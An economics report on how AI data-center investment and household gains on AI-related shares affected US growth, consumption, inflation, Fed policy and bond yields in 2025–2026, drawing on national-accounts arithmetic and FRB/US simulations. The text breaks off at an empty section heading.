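In September 2025 Furman calculated that information processing equipment and software made up 4 percent of GDP but accounted for 92 percent of GDP growth in the first half of that year. Lichtenberg (2025) reported in *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half* that the economy would have grown at an annual rate of 0.1 percent without these categories. Many commentators took this to mean that AI was keeping the US out of recession.

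The calculation leaves out imports. Companies imported so many computers in early 2025 that the import category grew at an annual rate of 236 percent in the first quarter. Carpinelli and colleagues subtracted technology imports from technology investment and compared the result with consumer spending. Their figures, in percentage points of annual growth, are as follows:

| Quarter of 2025 | GDP growth | Consumer spending | Technology investment minus technology imports |
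|---|---|---|---|
| First | −0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Second | 3.8 | 1.7 | 0.6 |
| Third | 4.3 | 2.4 | 0.2 |

Over the first two quarters, technology investment contributed 0.9 of the 3.2 points of growth after imports, or about 28 percent. Carpinelli and colleagues put its share over all three quarters at around 20 percent. Consumer spending contributed more than technology investment in every quarter.

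Shares of GDP growth can also total more than 100 percent when some categories shrink. Consumer spending accounted for 2.1 of the 3.2 points in the first half, or 66 percent. With the 92 percent, that makes 158 percent, because other parts of GDP, including home building, pulled growth down. When total growth is small, almost any healthy category can seem to account for most of it.

Furman himself did not think growth would have been near zero without the boom. He reasoned that interest rates and electricity prices would have been lower, so other sectors would have grown more. He thought this could have replaced, very roughly, half of the growth the AI boom added.

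*AI Spending Powers 65% of GDP Growth*, a short note from the investment firm Apollo, attributes about 1.3 of roughly 2 percentage points of growth over three quarters to AI investment. This figure appears to leave out imports. By contrast, the economist Joseph Briggs of Goldman Sachs described the effect of AI investment on US growth in 2025 as "basically zero", according to Futurism.

Most estimates that subtract imports lie between these two. Soto and colleagues' estimate for the last quarter of 2025 was 0.75 points before subtracting imports and 0.14 after, according to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026). In the first quarter of 2026, AI investment added 0.73 points even though net imports subtracted 0.45. Timing probably explains part of the jump. If a company imports servers in December and installs them in January, the imports count in one quarter and the investment in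 the next. Inventories make up the difference in total GDP, but Soto and colleagues don't include them. An average over several quarters is therefore more reliable than a single quarter. Combining Carpinelli and colleagues' figures for the first three quarters of 2025 with the 0.14 for the fourth gives about 0.3 points a year, although the two methods differ.

The third quarter of 2026 followed the same pattern. Consumer spending, which makes up about 65 percent of GDP, grew at a rate of 3.8 percent and contributed about 2.5 points of the 3.4 percent growth in the first official estimate. The bureau later raised its growth estimate to 4.3 percent (Brown, 2026, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*). AI investment again made a large contribution before imports are subtracted and a modest one afterward, and a rise in inventories explained much of the pickup from the previous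 quarter, according to Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026). The large contribution from consumers doesn't prove that the wealth effect is large, because people also spend more when their pay rises or they save less.

### The same sum for share gains

The size of the wealth effect from AI is the product of three numbers:

extra spending = share gain × part due to AI × MPC

Household shareholdings rose by $18.8 trillion in the year and a half to mid-2026. Inflation over that period was about 5 percent, so about $2.8 trillion of the gain only kept up with prices, leaving a real gain of $16 trillion. If two-fifths of that came from AI, as in Furman's figure for seven companies since late 2022, the AI gain is $6.4 trillion. At the county estimate of 3.2 cents per dollar, shareholders would eventually spend $205 billion more a year, or 0.6 percent of GDP. This is about twice what AI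 investment adds to GDP after subtracting imports. In Furman's simulation with the Fed's FRB/US model, the two contributions are roughly equal.

Several banks and universities have done a similar sum. Pantheon Macroeconomics, a forecasting firm, estimated that households' holdings of the "Magnificent Seven" technology companies rose by $3.8 trillion in 2025. Edwards (2026), in *AI capex and the ‘wealth effect’ from tech stocks*, reported Pantheon's estimate that this raised consumption by 0.4 percentage points and GDP growth by 0.3. Consumer spending was about $21 trillion a year at the time, so 0.4 percent is $84 billion:

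84 ÷ 3,800 = 0.022, or 2.2 cents per dollar

Pantheon also attributed nearly a fifth of the 2.2 percent GDP growth over the year, or about 0.4 points, to AI investment. Together with the wealth effect, that comes to a third of growth.

JPMorgan economists Abiel Reinhart and Michael Feroli estimated that US households had gained $5.2 trillion over the previous year on shares in 30 AI companies, according to Axios' *JPMorgan* (2025). This implied $180 billion of extra yearly spending, or 0.9 percent, which is 3.5 cents per dollar gained. Total spending had risen by 5.6 percent before inflation, so AI shares explained about a sixth of the rise.

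JPMorgan's estimate is $96 billion higher than Pantheon's, mostly because it uses a higher MPC. At Pantheon's MPC of 2.2 cents, JPMorgan's larger gain would produce about $115 billion of spending, so the larger gain accounts for only about $31 billion of the difference.

Byron Gangnes, an economist at the University of Hawaii, estimated that AI-related share gains had added $255 billion to $509 billion to consumer spending since late 2022, according to UH News' *U.S. would be growing more slowly without AI boom* (2026). That range would fit a gain of about $12.7 trillion and an MPC of 2 to 4 cents per dollar. Gangnes calculated that without both AI investment and the share gains, growth over the past year would have been between half a percentage point and just over one point lower, though he thought a recession would still have been unlikely.

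| Estimate | Period | Gain on AI shares ($ trillion) | Extra yearly spending ($ billion) | Percent of consumer spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pantheon | 2025 | 3.8 | 84 | 0.4 |
| JPMorgan | Year to October 2025 | 5.2 | 180 | 0.9 |
| University of Hawaii | Late 2022 to October 2026 | About 12.7 (implied) | 255 to 509 | 1.2 to 2.3 |

Each of these estimates multiplies a share-price gain by a marginal propensity to consume (MPC) from earlier research, so none independently measures the wealth effect. Their agreement that the effect is positive and moderate comes from that research. They also assume that a dollar gained on Nvidia shares affects spending as much as a dollar gained on any other share.

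Some of the extra consumer spending goes to imports, though probably a much smaller share than for AI investment, because consumers spend most of their money on services such as rent, restaurants and health care. Pantheon converts 0.4 points of consumption into 0.3 points of GDP, which is about what consumption's share of GDP alone would give, so it seems to deduct little or nothing for imports. If a tenth of the extra $205 billion went on foreign goods and travel, the effect on GDP would fall from 0.6 to 0.55 percent.

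### Which shares count as AI

AI's share of the market's rise is as uncertain as the MPC. Furman's two-fifths covers only seven companies. The 30 AI companies picked by JPMorgan analysts made up about 44 percent of the S&P 500's value in autumn 2025, up from 26 percent in 2022, according to Sherwood News. In 2025 the technology and communication sectors accounted for almost 60 percent of the rise in Morningstar's index of US shares, and Nvidia alone accounted for about 12 percent, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Goldman Sachs found that companies "directly involved in or adjacent to the AI boom" had gained more than $19 trillion in value between November 2022 and late 2025, according to Fortune (2025). Some of those gains went to foreign shareholders, who do most of their spending elsewhere.

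All of these definitions attribute a company's whole gain to AI, although technology companies would probably have grown somewhat without it. Furman's figures, roughly a tripling for the seven companies and a rise of about half for the rest, allow a rough correction. If the seven start at $10 and the others at $60, they rise to $30 and $90, and the seven account for $20 of the $50 total gain, or 40 percent. If the seven had only matched the rest of the market, they would have gained $5. The extra $15 is 30 percent of the total gain.

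Even 30 percent could be too high or too low. AI has also raised the value of power companies and makers of cooling equipment, which are counted in the rest of the market. Other companies may have lost value because investors expect AI to replace their products, or because higher interest rates have hurt them. Reinhart and Feroli note that enthusiasm about AI might also be holding up other shares and property prices, which would make the total effect larger.

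This table shows the extra spending from the $16 trillion gain at different marginal propensities to consume (MPCs). The 1.7-cent MPC is the national estimate that accounts for how much of the stock market the rich own.

| Part of the gain due to AI | At 1.7 cents per dollar | At 3.2 cents per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| 30 percent | $82 billion (0.2% of GDP) | $154 billion (0.5% of GDP) |
| 40 percent | $109 billion (0.3% of GDP) | $205 billion (0.6% of GDP) |
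| 60 percent | $163 billion (0.5% of GDP) | $307 billion (0.9% of GDP) |

The range is wide, but most of it lies at or above the 0.3 percent of GDP that AI investment adds after imports. The wealth effect from AI shares is therefore probably at least as large as the direct effect of AI investment on demand for US output, unless the low estimates of both the MPC and AI's part are right. Shares outside AI have also gained, so the wealth effect from the whole stock market is larger.

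### Investment and share prices affect each other

The two channels are hard to separate because each one feeds the other. Announcing a data center can raise a company's market value by more than the data center costs. JPMorgan described cases in which an investment of $15 million per megawatt of capacity added $25 million to a company's market value (Fortune, June 2026). At that rate, a one-gigawatt data center costs $15 billion and makes shareholders $25 billion richer. If three-quarters of the cost goes to imports, construction adds a one-time $3.75 billion to demand for US output. If shareholders spend 3.2 cents a year per dollar of added wealth, they spend $800 million more each year for as long as the higher value lasts, which exceeds the construction's contribution after five years. Analysts can correctly attribute this extra spending to either the stock market or AI investment.

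Share prices also affect investment. The large AI companies used to pay for nearly all their investment from retained earnings. In late 2025 their capital spending began to exceed the cash from their operations, and they raised over $100 billion of new debt, according to Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's blog. JPMorgan expected the hyperscalers to invest more than $1.1 trillion in 2027 and to generate somewhat more than $900 billion in operating cash flow. High share prices make it easier to cover the difference. Pantheon and Gangnes both warn that investment and consumption could fall together.

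AI investment also raises consumption without any change in share prices. Electricians who wire data centers spend their wages, and the national accounts record this spending under consumption (C), along with shareholders' purchases. It is part of the multiplier on AI investment rather than a wealth effect. Higher profits at a chip designer also raise its share price, so an apparent wealth effect may have begun with another company's investment.

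Once data centers are running, sales of their services also count toward GDP. In examples from Carpinelli and colleagues, a consumer paying for ChatGPT adds to consumption, a company training a new model adds to investment, a government department running models on Microsoft's cloud adds to government purchases, and a foreign firm using Google's cloud adds to exports. They estimate that a fully used data center could earn back its cost in about a year, so these sales could soon add as much to GDP as the investment does. The extra spending would not necessarily raise inflation or interest rates, because the new data centers also increase the supply of these services.

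### Crowding out other investment

AI investment may also have replaced other investment. Furman calculates that private investment other than computers, communication equipment and data centers fell from 16.8 percent of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1 percent. That drop equals about $235 billion a year, more than twice what AI investment adds after imports. Over the past year, spending on nonresidential construction other than data centers and power fell by 13 percent after adjusting for costs, with factories down 22 percent and offices and warehouses down 13 percent each. Home building shrank at a rate of 3.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, which Rainey attributes to competition from data centers.

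Equipment investment followed the same pattern earlier in the boom. In the last quarter of 2025, investment in computer and communication equipment rose 61 percent, while investment in other equipment fell 17 percent, according to a Pantheon note that Fortune (2026) reported in February.

AI investment may have caused only part of the decline. Factory construction had surged in the years before, so some of the fall may be a return to normal, and demand for offices has been weak since the pandemic. Higher interest rates also reduce construction, and shareholders' spending may have helped raise those rates. Data centers compete with other projects for electricians, land and power, and any decline from that competition is due to AI investment. Nobody has estimated how much of the 0.7 percent each cause accounts for.

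The reason other investment fell matters for bond yields. If data centers take workers and materials from other building projects, total demand rises by less than AI investment does, and the Fed has less reason to raise rates. If higher rates caused the decline, it suggests that yields have already risen in response to the extra demand.

The table sets out the channels in percent of GDP.

| Channel | Size | Import leakage | Where it shows up | Main uncertainty |
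|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI investment | 1.3 above trend, about 0.3 after imports | About three-quarters | Investment and imports | The import share, and which spending counts as AI |
| Wealth effect from AI shares | 0.2 to 0.9, once spending has adjusted | Probably small | Consumption | The MPC, and how much of the share gain is due to AI |
| Wages and profits from AI investment | No separate estimate | Probably small | Consumption | Overlap with the wealth effect |
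| Sales of AI services | No separate estimate | Small for services from US data centers | Consumption, investment, government purchases and exports | How much goes to final buyers |
| Other private investment | Down 0.7 since 2023–24 | Large for equipment, small for buildings | Investment | How much of the fall AI caused |

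## Model simulations: the boom with and without the share-price gains

Calculations from the national accounts leave out how parts of the economy react to one another. Simulations of the whole economy include these reactions, such as the Fed's response to extra demand. In November 2026, Furman used FRB/US, the Fed staff's large model, to compare the actual economy with one that had no AI boom. Chinn (2026), in *Furman and FRB/US on the AI Boom’s Impact*, recommended the exercise to readers who want this wider view.

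### How the model replays history

Fed staff have used the FRB/US model for forecasting and policy analysis since 1996. It has 284 equations covering households, businesses, government, trade and financial markets. Economists estimated about 60 of them from decades of data, and most of the rest are definitions and sums, such as the equation that adds up the components of GDP. In the consumer spending equations, as in Davis and Palumbo's, households adjust their spending gradually toward a target that depends on their income and wealth. The Fed publishes the code, so anyone can run the model. Claude, an AI system, ran the simulations under Furman's direction.

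Models of this kind need corrections to match history. Suppose the equation for consumer spending gives growth of 2 percent in a quarter when actual growth was 2.5 percent. The economist adds 0.5 points to the equation for that quarter, and makes the same sort of correction, called a tracking residual, to every equation in every quarter. The model then reproduces history exactly. Next, the economist changes one input, keeps the corrections and solves the equations again. If lower share prices cut the uncorrected figure from 2 percent to 1.7 percent, simulated growth is 2.2 percent, and the estimated effect of share prices is 0.3 points. Both runs include the pandemic, the tariffs and the oil shock, so their effects largely cancel out when the runs are compared.

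The model matches history exactly because the corrections guarantee it, so the match is not evidence that the model is right. A model with a wealth effect twice as large would match history just as well but give a different result for the boom without the share-price gains.

### AI investment alone

Furman's first input was AI investment above its earlier trend. This excess began to climb in mid-2024 and reached 1.3 percent of GDP by the third quarter of 2026, or about 0.3 percent after subtracting imports.

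He also had to decide how the Fed behaves. He used the model's default, an "inertial" rule, under which the Fed moves its rate only part of the way each quarter. A common version is:

policy rate = 0.85 × last quarter's rate + 0.15 × Taylor rule's rate

The simulations use a Taylor rule with a weight of 1 on the output gap. If the rule implies a rate 1 percentage point higher, the Fed raises the rate by 0.15 points in the first quarter and another 0.13 in the second, for a total of about half a point within a year.

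Households, firms and investors in the simulation forecast from past patterns in the data, so nobody spends more because a new AI system makes them expect to be richer in the future. The simulation therefore leaves out the "counting-the-chickens" spending that Goolsbee worries about.

Under these assumptions, the extra AI investment had raised GDP by roughly 0.3 percent by that quarter and lowered the unemployment rate by 0.1 points. The effect on GDP is about the same size as the original demand for US output, so the multiplier seems to have added about as much as higher interest rates took away.

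The effect would grow if the buildout continued. Furman expected AI investment to reach 1.6 percent of GDP above trend by the end of 2026. If investment stayed at that level, GDP would be about 0.45 percent higher at the end of 2028 and unemployment 0.25 percentage points lower. If it kept growing by half a percent of GDP a year, GDP would be about 0.7 percent higher and unemployment 0.35 points lower.

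### Adding the gains on AI shares

The second run includes the rise in AI shares. In *What If?*, a collection of simulated alternative histories, Furman modeled the rise as investors expecting higher earnings. If he had instead assumed that investors accepted a lower return on shares, companies could also have raised money more cheaply, and investment would have risen for a reason unrelated to household spending. With higher expected earnings, the gain affects the economy mainly through shareholders' spending, so the difference between the two runs is a fair measure of the wealth effect after the Fed's response.

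| Effect by the third quarter of 2026 | AI investment alone | AI investment and share gains | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP (percent) | +0.3 | +0.6 | +0.3 |
| Unemployment (points) | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.2 |

On these figures, the share gains account for half of the effect on GDP and two-thirds of the effect on unemployment, but rounding makes both fractions uncertain. "About 0.6 percent" could be anything from 0.55 to 0.65, and "about 0.3" anything from 0.25 to 0.35, so the share gains could account for 36 to 62 percent of the effect on GDP. For unemployment the range is 40 to 86 percent. The difference between the two fractions may therefore be due only to rounding.

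The simulated wealth effect is 0.3 percent of GDP, half the 0.6 percent found by multiplying a $6.4 trillion gain on AI shares by 3.2 cents per dollar. If the gain in Furman's simulation was about that size, his result implies about 1.6 cents of extra output per dollar of gain. The simulated effect is smaller partly because the Fed raises its rate, which removes some of the extra demand, and partly because households spend a gain over a year or two and much of the rise in share prices is recent.

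### What the simulation implies for yields and inflation

With both parts of the boom included, the policy rate was about 0.35 percentage points higher in the third quarter of 2026 than it would have been without them. The rule above accounts for most of this, since it would have raised the rate by 0.31 points by then if the output gap had widened steadily from zero in mid-2024 to 0.6 percent. If the gap stayed at 0.6 percent, the increase would keep growing toward 0.6 points.

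The table shows the implied effect on the 10-year yield if investors expect the higher policy rate to last three, five or ten years. It divides the policy-rate effect equally between AI investment and the share-price gains, in line with their effects on GDP.

| Policy rate 0.35 points higher for | Rise in 10-year yield, whole AI boom (points) | Part due to share gains (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Three years | 0.11 | 0.05 |
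| Five years | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| Ten years | 0.35 | 0.18 |

Three to five years seems the most reasonable assumption, since the buildout may well continue through 2028. The AI boom as a whole would then have raised the yield by 0.1 to 0.2 points, and shareholders' spending alone would have raised it by less than 0.1 points. The actual yield rose by 0.90 points in the year to December 4, and some of the simulated effect dates from before that year. These estimates cover only the expected policy rate and leave out any rise in the term premium from AI companies' borrowing.

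The effect on inflation is tiny because inflation in this model responds little to unemployment. When Furman removed all of the 2021 pandemic stimulus in another simulation, unemployment rose by about 0.9 points at its peak and core inflation fell by less than 0.2 points. When he had the Fed follow the inertial rule from mid-2021, unemployment rose by about the same amount and core inflation fell by about 0.1 points. At those ratios, a 0.3-point fall in unemployment adds 0.03 to 0.07 points to inflation, so the Fed in the simulation raises its rate almost entirely because output is higher.

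Furman also simulated the US economy without the tariffs of 2025 and 2026, using the same model and policy rule. In this simulation, the policy rate was about 0.4 percentage points lower by mid-2026, which means the tariffs raised it slightly more than the whole AI boom did. He warns that models that treat trade in more detail may suit tariffs better.

### Where the model could be wrong

Furman says that FRB/US tends to show small responses to any change. He thinks this is partly a strength, because the model includes offsetting reactions that simpler calculations leave out, and partly a weakness, because economists estimated it on data from "placid times". His simulation of the 2009 stimulus slightly supports the view that the model understates responses. Even when he doubled the stimulus, its effect on GDP was near the low end of the range that the Congressional Budget Office had estimated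 for the original. If the model understates responses in general, the true effects of AI investment and share gains, including their effect on yields, are larger than his figures.

The weak response of inflation matters more for interest rates. FRB/US failed to predict the inflation of 2021 and 2022, which Furman attributes to this weakness. With the Phillips curve slope of 0.2 used earlier, an output gap of 0.6 percent adds 0.12 points to inflation instead of about 0.05, and the Taylor rule eventually adds another 0.1 points to the policy rate. The county data imply a larger effect. Chodorow-Reich and colleagues estimated that a 1 percent rise in national hours comes with a 1.5 percent rise in wages over two years. If hours rose by 0.6 percent, in line with output, wages would rise by 0.9 percent, or 0.45 percent a year. If firms passed all of that on to customers, the rule would eventually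 add about 0.6 points to the policy rate, doubling the effect. Firms probably wouldn't pass on all of it, and the higher rate would itself reduce demand. Still, no other assumption in the exercise could raise the effect on yields as much.

FRB/US also lacks much detail on supply chains. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found that prices have climbed in industries that sell directly to data centers, such as memory chips. Leaving out this inflation from AI investment makes the share-price gains look more important than they are.

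The model allows for few differences among consumers, and the resulting error is probably in the other direction. People with high incomes own most AI shares and seem to spend less of each dollar gained. RSM quotes estimates from Beach and colleagues that, for shares alone, the top 20 percent by income spend 0.65 cents of each dollar gained and everyone else spends 1.49 cents. Weighted by share ownership, the average is about 0.8 cents. If households in FRB/US spend about the usual 3 cents, using 0.8 cents instead would cut the contribution of share gains to GDP from 0.3 percent to less than 0.1 percent. That is probably too low, given the higher Swedish estimate for rich households.

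According to Baker (2026), in *Mysteries of the AI Bubble*, Furman moved toward a small figure eight days after publishing the simulation, arguing that the wealth effect has been only about 1 cent per dollar since the pandemic. He reasons that consumption is not an unusually large part of GDP, despite the enormous rise in share wealth. The argument has some force, because household shareholdings rose from about 1.5 times GDP at the end of 2022 to 2.2 times in mid-2026, which at 3 cents per dollar should eventually raise consumption by about 2 percent of GDP. But nearly half of that rise came in the second quarter of 2026, too late to have had much effect. Households were also still spending their pandemic savings in 2022, which makes that year a poor starting point. As with other national data, there is no comparison group, so the evidence for 1 cent is weaker than the county evidence for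 3.

Dean Baker, an economist who has long warned of an AI bubble, offers another explanation. Since the pandemic, the cost of buying a home has risen about 20 percent more than the cost of renting one, after inflation. The national accounts treat a home purchase as investment, but buyers may think of their higher mortgage payments as spending. Baker adds 20 percent to the $2,652 billion that the accounts record as homeowners' rent, which gives $530 billion of hidden consumption, or 1.6 percent of GDP. He calls the idea speculative. His estimate is probably too high, because people who bought before prices rose don't have the higher payments. The hidden consumption also matters little for bond yields, because a family that pays more for an existing house transfers money to the seller, and the purchase uses no extra workers or materials.

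Furman left out any productivity gain from AI. Such a gain would reduce the output gap and the rise in rates. If AI had already added 0.2 percent to capacity, the gap would be 0.4 percent instead of 0.6 percent, and the eventual rise in the policy rate would be a third smaller. The omission probably matters little so far, because Furman sees only small and debatable signs of such a gain, and Carollo and colleagues think the recent pickup in productivity mostly reflects causes that predate generative AI.

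Expected productivity gains work in the opposite direction, because people who foresee them spend and invest more now. On Furman's page, switching to forward-looking expectations raised the 2009 stimulus's peak effect on GDP from 1.4 to 1.8 percent. That simulation had the Fed's rate stuck at zero, so the difference today would probably be smaller. Forward-looking investors would also push up long-term yields as soon as they foresaw a higher policy rate.

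### If the gains disappear

FRB/US responds roughly equally to positive and negative shocks, so Furman's estimate for the end of the boom is the boom's effect in reverse, but faster. He estimates that if AI investment fell back and the gains on AI shares vanished, GDP growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter of a point lower in the second, slowing the economy without causing a recession.

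Econbrowser's *An AI Boom Reversal* (2026) reaches a similar result without a full model. If companies stop buying servers, investment and imports fall together, and the effect on GDP is close to zero as long as the two have similar multipliers. Lower share prices would slow consumption, but consumption grew by 2.5 percent in the year to the third quarter, so Chinn did not expect the slowdown to turn GDP growth negative. His later post, *Equities Held by Households, 2000 and Now* (2026), calculates that a $3 trillion loss, about what shareholders lost in one week in early November, would reduce consumption by about $80 billion, or less than 0.4 percent of consumer spending.

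In *Downside Risk to the Stock Market and Consumption*, Atlanta Fed economists Mitra and Rapach (2026) studied larger falls in the S&P 500, of 25, 35 and 50 percent. They count five falls of more than 25 percent since the mid-20th century. They consider another one possible because share prices, relative to average earnings over the previous ten years, are approaching levels last seen at the peak of the internet boom. At such prices, a shift in investors' mood could do a lot of damage.

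Mitra and Rapach estimate how much spending responds to share prices by combining household wealth, the part of it held in shares, and the marginal propensity to consume. They find that this response has strengthened over time, and project declines in consumption that are large by historical standards.

The next table does a simple version of this calculation for the three falls. It multiplies the loss on the $74 trillion of shares that households held in mid-2026 by each of three MPCs discussed so far, then divides by yearly consumer spending of $22.5 trillion. The last three columns show the eventual percentage fall in consumer spending if share prices stay down and the Fed does nothing.

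| Fall in share prices | Loss ($ trillion) | At 1 cent | At 1.7 cents | At 3.2 cents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 percent | 18.5 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 2.6 |
| 35 percent | 25.9 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 3.7 |
| 50 percent | 37.0 | 1.6 | 2.8 | 5.3 |

In a similar calculation, Baker assumed a 30 percent fall in share prices and 3 cents less spending per dollar of lost wealth, which would cut spending by $720 billion a year, just over 2 percent of GDP. He thinks this, together with a collapse in AI investment, would almost certainly cause a recession. In *Too many thoughts on AI driven spending*, Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute, a Washington research group, considered a milder case in which share prices fall from 40 times earnings to 30. He put the loss at $10 trillion and used 2 cents per dollar, which reduces spending by $200 billion, or about 0.65 percent of GDP. He noted that the effect in any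 one year would be smaller if prices took more than a year to fall.

These results look much worse than Furman's, mostly because the assumed losses are bigger. At 3.2 cents per dollar of wealth, a 25 percent fall in the market reduces spending by $592 billion, or about 1.8 percent of GDP. That is six times the 0.3 percent that the share gains add in FRB/US. Furman's reversal removes only the gains on AI shares. If those gains were about $6.4 trillion, a 25 percent fall in the whole market would be almost three times as large. The remaining factor of two comes from the time households take to adjust and from reactions the simple calculation leaves out, mainly lower interest rates.

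### Do losses hit harder than gains?

A symmetric model can't show whether spending responds more to losses than to gains. In the county data, the two responses are about the same, and spending held up after share prices fell in 2022. A very large fall might be different, because it would leave some families with too little in reserve. In the Swedish records, people with savings of less than six months' income spent almost 40 cents of each dollar gained. If a crash pushed more families into that group, their spending would become more sensitive to further losses. Most shares belong to people with far more savings than that, though, so this would have little effect on national spending.

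Companies and lenders are a more likely source of asymmetry. In *A falling stock market could put a dent in consumer spending* (Marketplace, 2026), Jeffrey Korzenik, an economist at the bank Fifth Third, says that a serious fall in share prices could make even unrelated manufacturers less willing to invest. Chinn thinks a disorderly fall would also raise uncertainty, which by itself reduces demand. Lenders have already become more cautious. *After the Bubble Bursts* (Krugman, 2026) reports that the hyperscalers' shares had fallen 27 percent from their peak by November 8, and that the cost of insuring AI companies' bonds against default had soared. Companies that rely on borrowing may have to cut investment quickly when lenders pull back, but when credit is easy they can raise it only as fast as they can find chips, land and electricity. Furman lists the financial system among the things FRB/US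 handles poorly, so his reversal probably understates the damage from a credit squeeze.

The gains built up over almost four years, which gave the Fed time to respond, but a crash could remove them within months. If the Fed followed the inertial rule, it would make only about half of the needed rate cut in the first year.

In practice the Fed has moved much faster than that after share prices fell. Cieslak and Vissing-Jorgensen (2020), in *The Economics of the Fed Put*, found that low share returns have predicted easier policy since the mid-1990s. At their estimate of 1.27 percentage points for each 10 percent fall, a 25 percent fall would bring cuts of about 3.2 points. If the policy rate stayed that much lower for three years, the 10-year yield would fall by almost a full point, about as much as it rose over the past year. The Fed would probably cut by less than 3.2 points, because the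 estimate includes the recessions of 2001 and 2008, when the Fed was also responding to other problems, and because inflation is now above target. Even half that cut would be far more than the 0.35 points by which the boom raised the policy rate in Furman's simulation. A steep fall in yields after a crash would therefore not prove that shareholders' spending had raised them by the same amount during the boom.

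## Inflation and the Federal Reserve: has the extra demand reached prices and policy?

Shareholders' extra spending can raise bond yields through the policy rate only if Fed officials respond to it or investors expect them to. Officials might wait until inflation rises, or they might act earlier if they see share gains adding to demand and expect inflation to follow. Records of Fed meetings show how officials think about this, and price data show how much inflation there has been.

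### How Fed officials talk about share prices

To learn why the Fed tends to cut rates after share prices fall, Cieslak and Vissing-Jorgensen read every passage about the stock market in the minutes of 184 meetings between 1994 and 2016. They sorted the 975 passages by hand, according to whether each treated share prices as a cause of economic changes, treated them as a forecast, discussed what moves them, or only described recent movements. Of the passages that treated share prices as a cause, 257 concerned consumer spending, and 213 of those referred to the wealth effect. Only 32 concerned business investment.

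About half of the 975 passages come from a single staff section on financial markets, which often only describes recent price movements. Of the passages in which policymakers discussed share prices, more than 70 percent treated the market as a cause. The Fed words its minutes carefully, so Cieslak and Vissing-Jorgensen also checked the full transcripts, which come out five years later. Of the remarks about the market by Alan Greenspan, Ben Bernanke and Janet Yellen, who all chaired the Fed, 43 percent described share prices as a cause and 15 percent as a predictor.

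An official might mention the wealth effect to justify a decision already made on the basis of other data. Cieslak and Vissing-Jorgensen therefore tested whether passages about share prices in the Fed's minutes predict changes in the policy rate. When the minutes contained 2.6 more passages than usual about falling share prices (one standard deviation), the policy rate ended up 0.32 percentage points lower. Passages about rising share prices did not predict rate increases.

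Most of the evidence that the Fed responds to share prices is about falls. Bjørnland and Leitemo estimate that a 1 percent rise in share prices adds 4 to 7 basis points to the policy rate, but their estimate treats gains and losses alike and may overstate the response to a boom. A response to gains would be hard to find between 1994 and 2016 even if one exists, because those years contain few periods of rising rates and the Fed kept its rate near zero from the end of 2008 to the end of 2015 while share prices recovered.

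### The rate increases of 1999 and 2000

During the dot-com boom, the Fed raised its policy rate six times between June 1999 and May 2000, from 4.75 to 6.5 percent. The first three increases only reversed cuts it had made in the autumn of 1998, after Russia's default frightened investors.

In early 2000, Greenspan defended the rate increases by arguing that faster productivity growth was raising demand, through a wealth effect, before it raised supply. Investors expected higher profits and bid up share prices, and shareholders eventually spent 3 or 4 cents of each extra dollar of wealth. The spending came quickly, while the extra output would take years. In the minutes from those years, officials also thought share prices affected the economy mainly through consumption. Goolsbee's argument about 2026 is very similar to Greenspan's.

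Core inflation was still below 2 percent, so critics could say the Fed was fighting inflation that had not appeared. Economists also disagreed about how central banks should respond to share prices. Bernanke and Mark Gertler argued in 1999 that a central bank should respond to them only as far as they affect expected inflation, and found that the Fed had largely done so. Stephen Cecchetti and three co-authors argued in 2000 that reacting to asset prices directly would make growth and inflation steadier. Greenspan's reasoning fits Bernanke and Gertler's rule if his inflation forecast was right, but the 2001 recession ended the boom before the forecast could be tested.

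The 10-year yield averaged 4.7 percent in January 1999 and 6.7 percent in January 2000. The S&P 500 peaked that March and had fallen about 14 percent by the end of the year. The yield averaged 5.2 percent in December, although the policy rate was still 6.5 percent.

A reversal of the wealth effect may not fully explain this, because the yield began to fall before share prices did. The government was also running a budget surplus and buying back long-term bonds, and investors could see the economy slowing. In 2001 the Fed cut its rate to 1.75 percent, yet the 10-year yield averaged 5.1 percent that December. Investors had expected some of the cuts and regarded most of them as temporary, so even such large cuts had little effect on the long-term yield.

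The boom of 2026 resembles the internet bubble in some ways. Fed staff estimate the extra return shares offer over bonds by comparing expected company earnings with share prices and long-term interest rates. According to the Federal Reserve's July minutes, the internet bubble was the only time in recent history when that extra return was lower. Inflation is different this time, however. Core inflation was 3.3 percent in October 2026, so officials had reason to raise rates whatever share prices did.

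### The decisions of 2026

The Fed kept its policy rate in a range of 3.5 to 3.75 percent from the start of the year through July. In June, at Warsh's first meeting as chairman, officials expected inflation to start falling as the effects of tariffs and higher energy prices faded. Most of them also described scenarios in which AI-related demand, the Middle East conflict or tariffs kept inflation high. Almost all thought some rate increase would be appropriate in those cases, according to Axios' *Fed saw "upside risks" to inflation, disagreed on rate path* (2026).

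The Fed voted 9 to 3 in July to leave the rate unchanged. Beth Hammack, Neel Kashkari and Lorie Logan, who run the Fed's regional banks in Cleveland, Minneapolis and Dallas, wanted a quarter-point increase. Officials who favored an increase said prices were rising across many categories, and a few thought acting early would avoid steeper increases later.

In September all twelve voters supported a quarter-point increase. Warsh said the Fed needed to be confident that underlying inflation was falling toward 2 percent quickly enough, and that it was not confident after seeing the summer's figures. Prices in too many categories were still rising by more than 3 percent a year.

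The committee voted 10 to 2 in October to leave the rate unchanged, with Hammack and Fed governor Lisa Cook favoring an increase. In its statement, reproduced in Morningstar's *Text of Fed's October Monetary Policy Statement* (2026), the committee said it wanted more information. Officials hoped to learn, among other things, whether demand for AI investment would last, according to Eastmoney's *美联储10月会议纪要：几乎所有官员认为仍需进一步加息* (2026), a Chinese news report on the minutes.

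By November Fed officials were mostly debating how fast to raise interest rates. Fed governor Christopher Waller wanted the committee to consider a half-point increase in December. John Williams, president of the New York Fed, replied that he didn't think the situation called for "dramatic action," the Associated Press reported (Rugaber 2026, *Fed minutes*). Williams did not blame AI or share prices in that remark.

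### Which mechanism officials named

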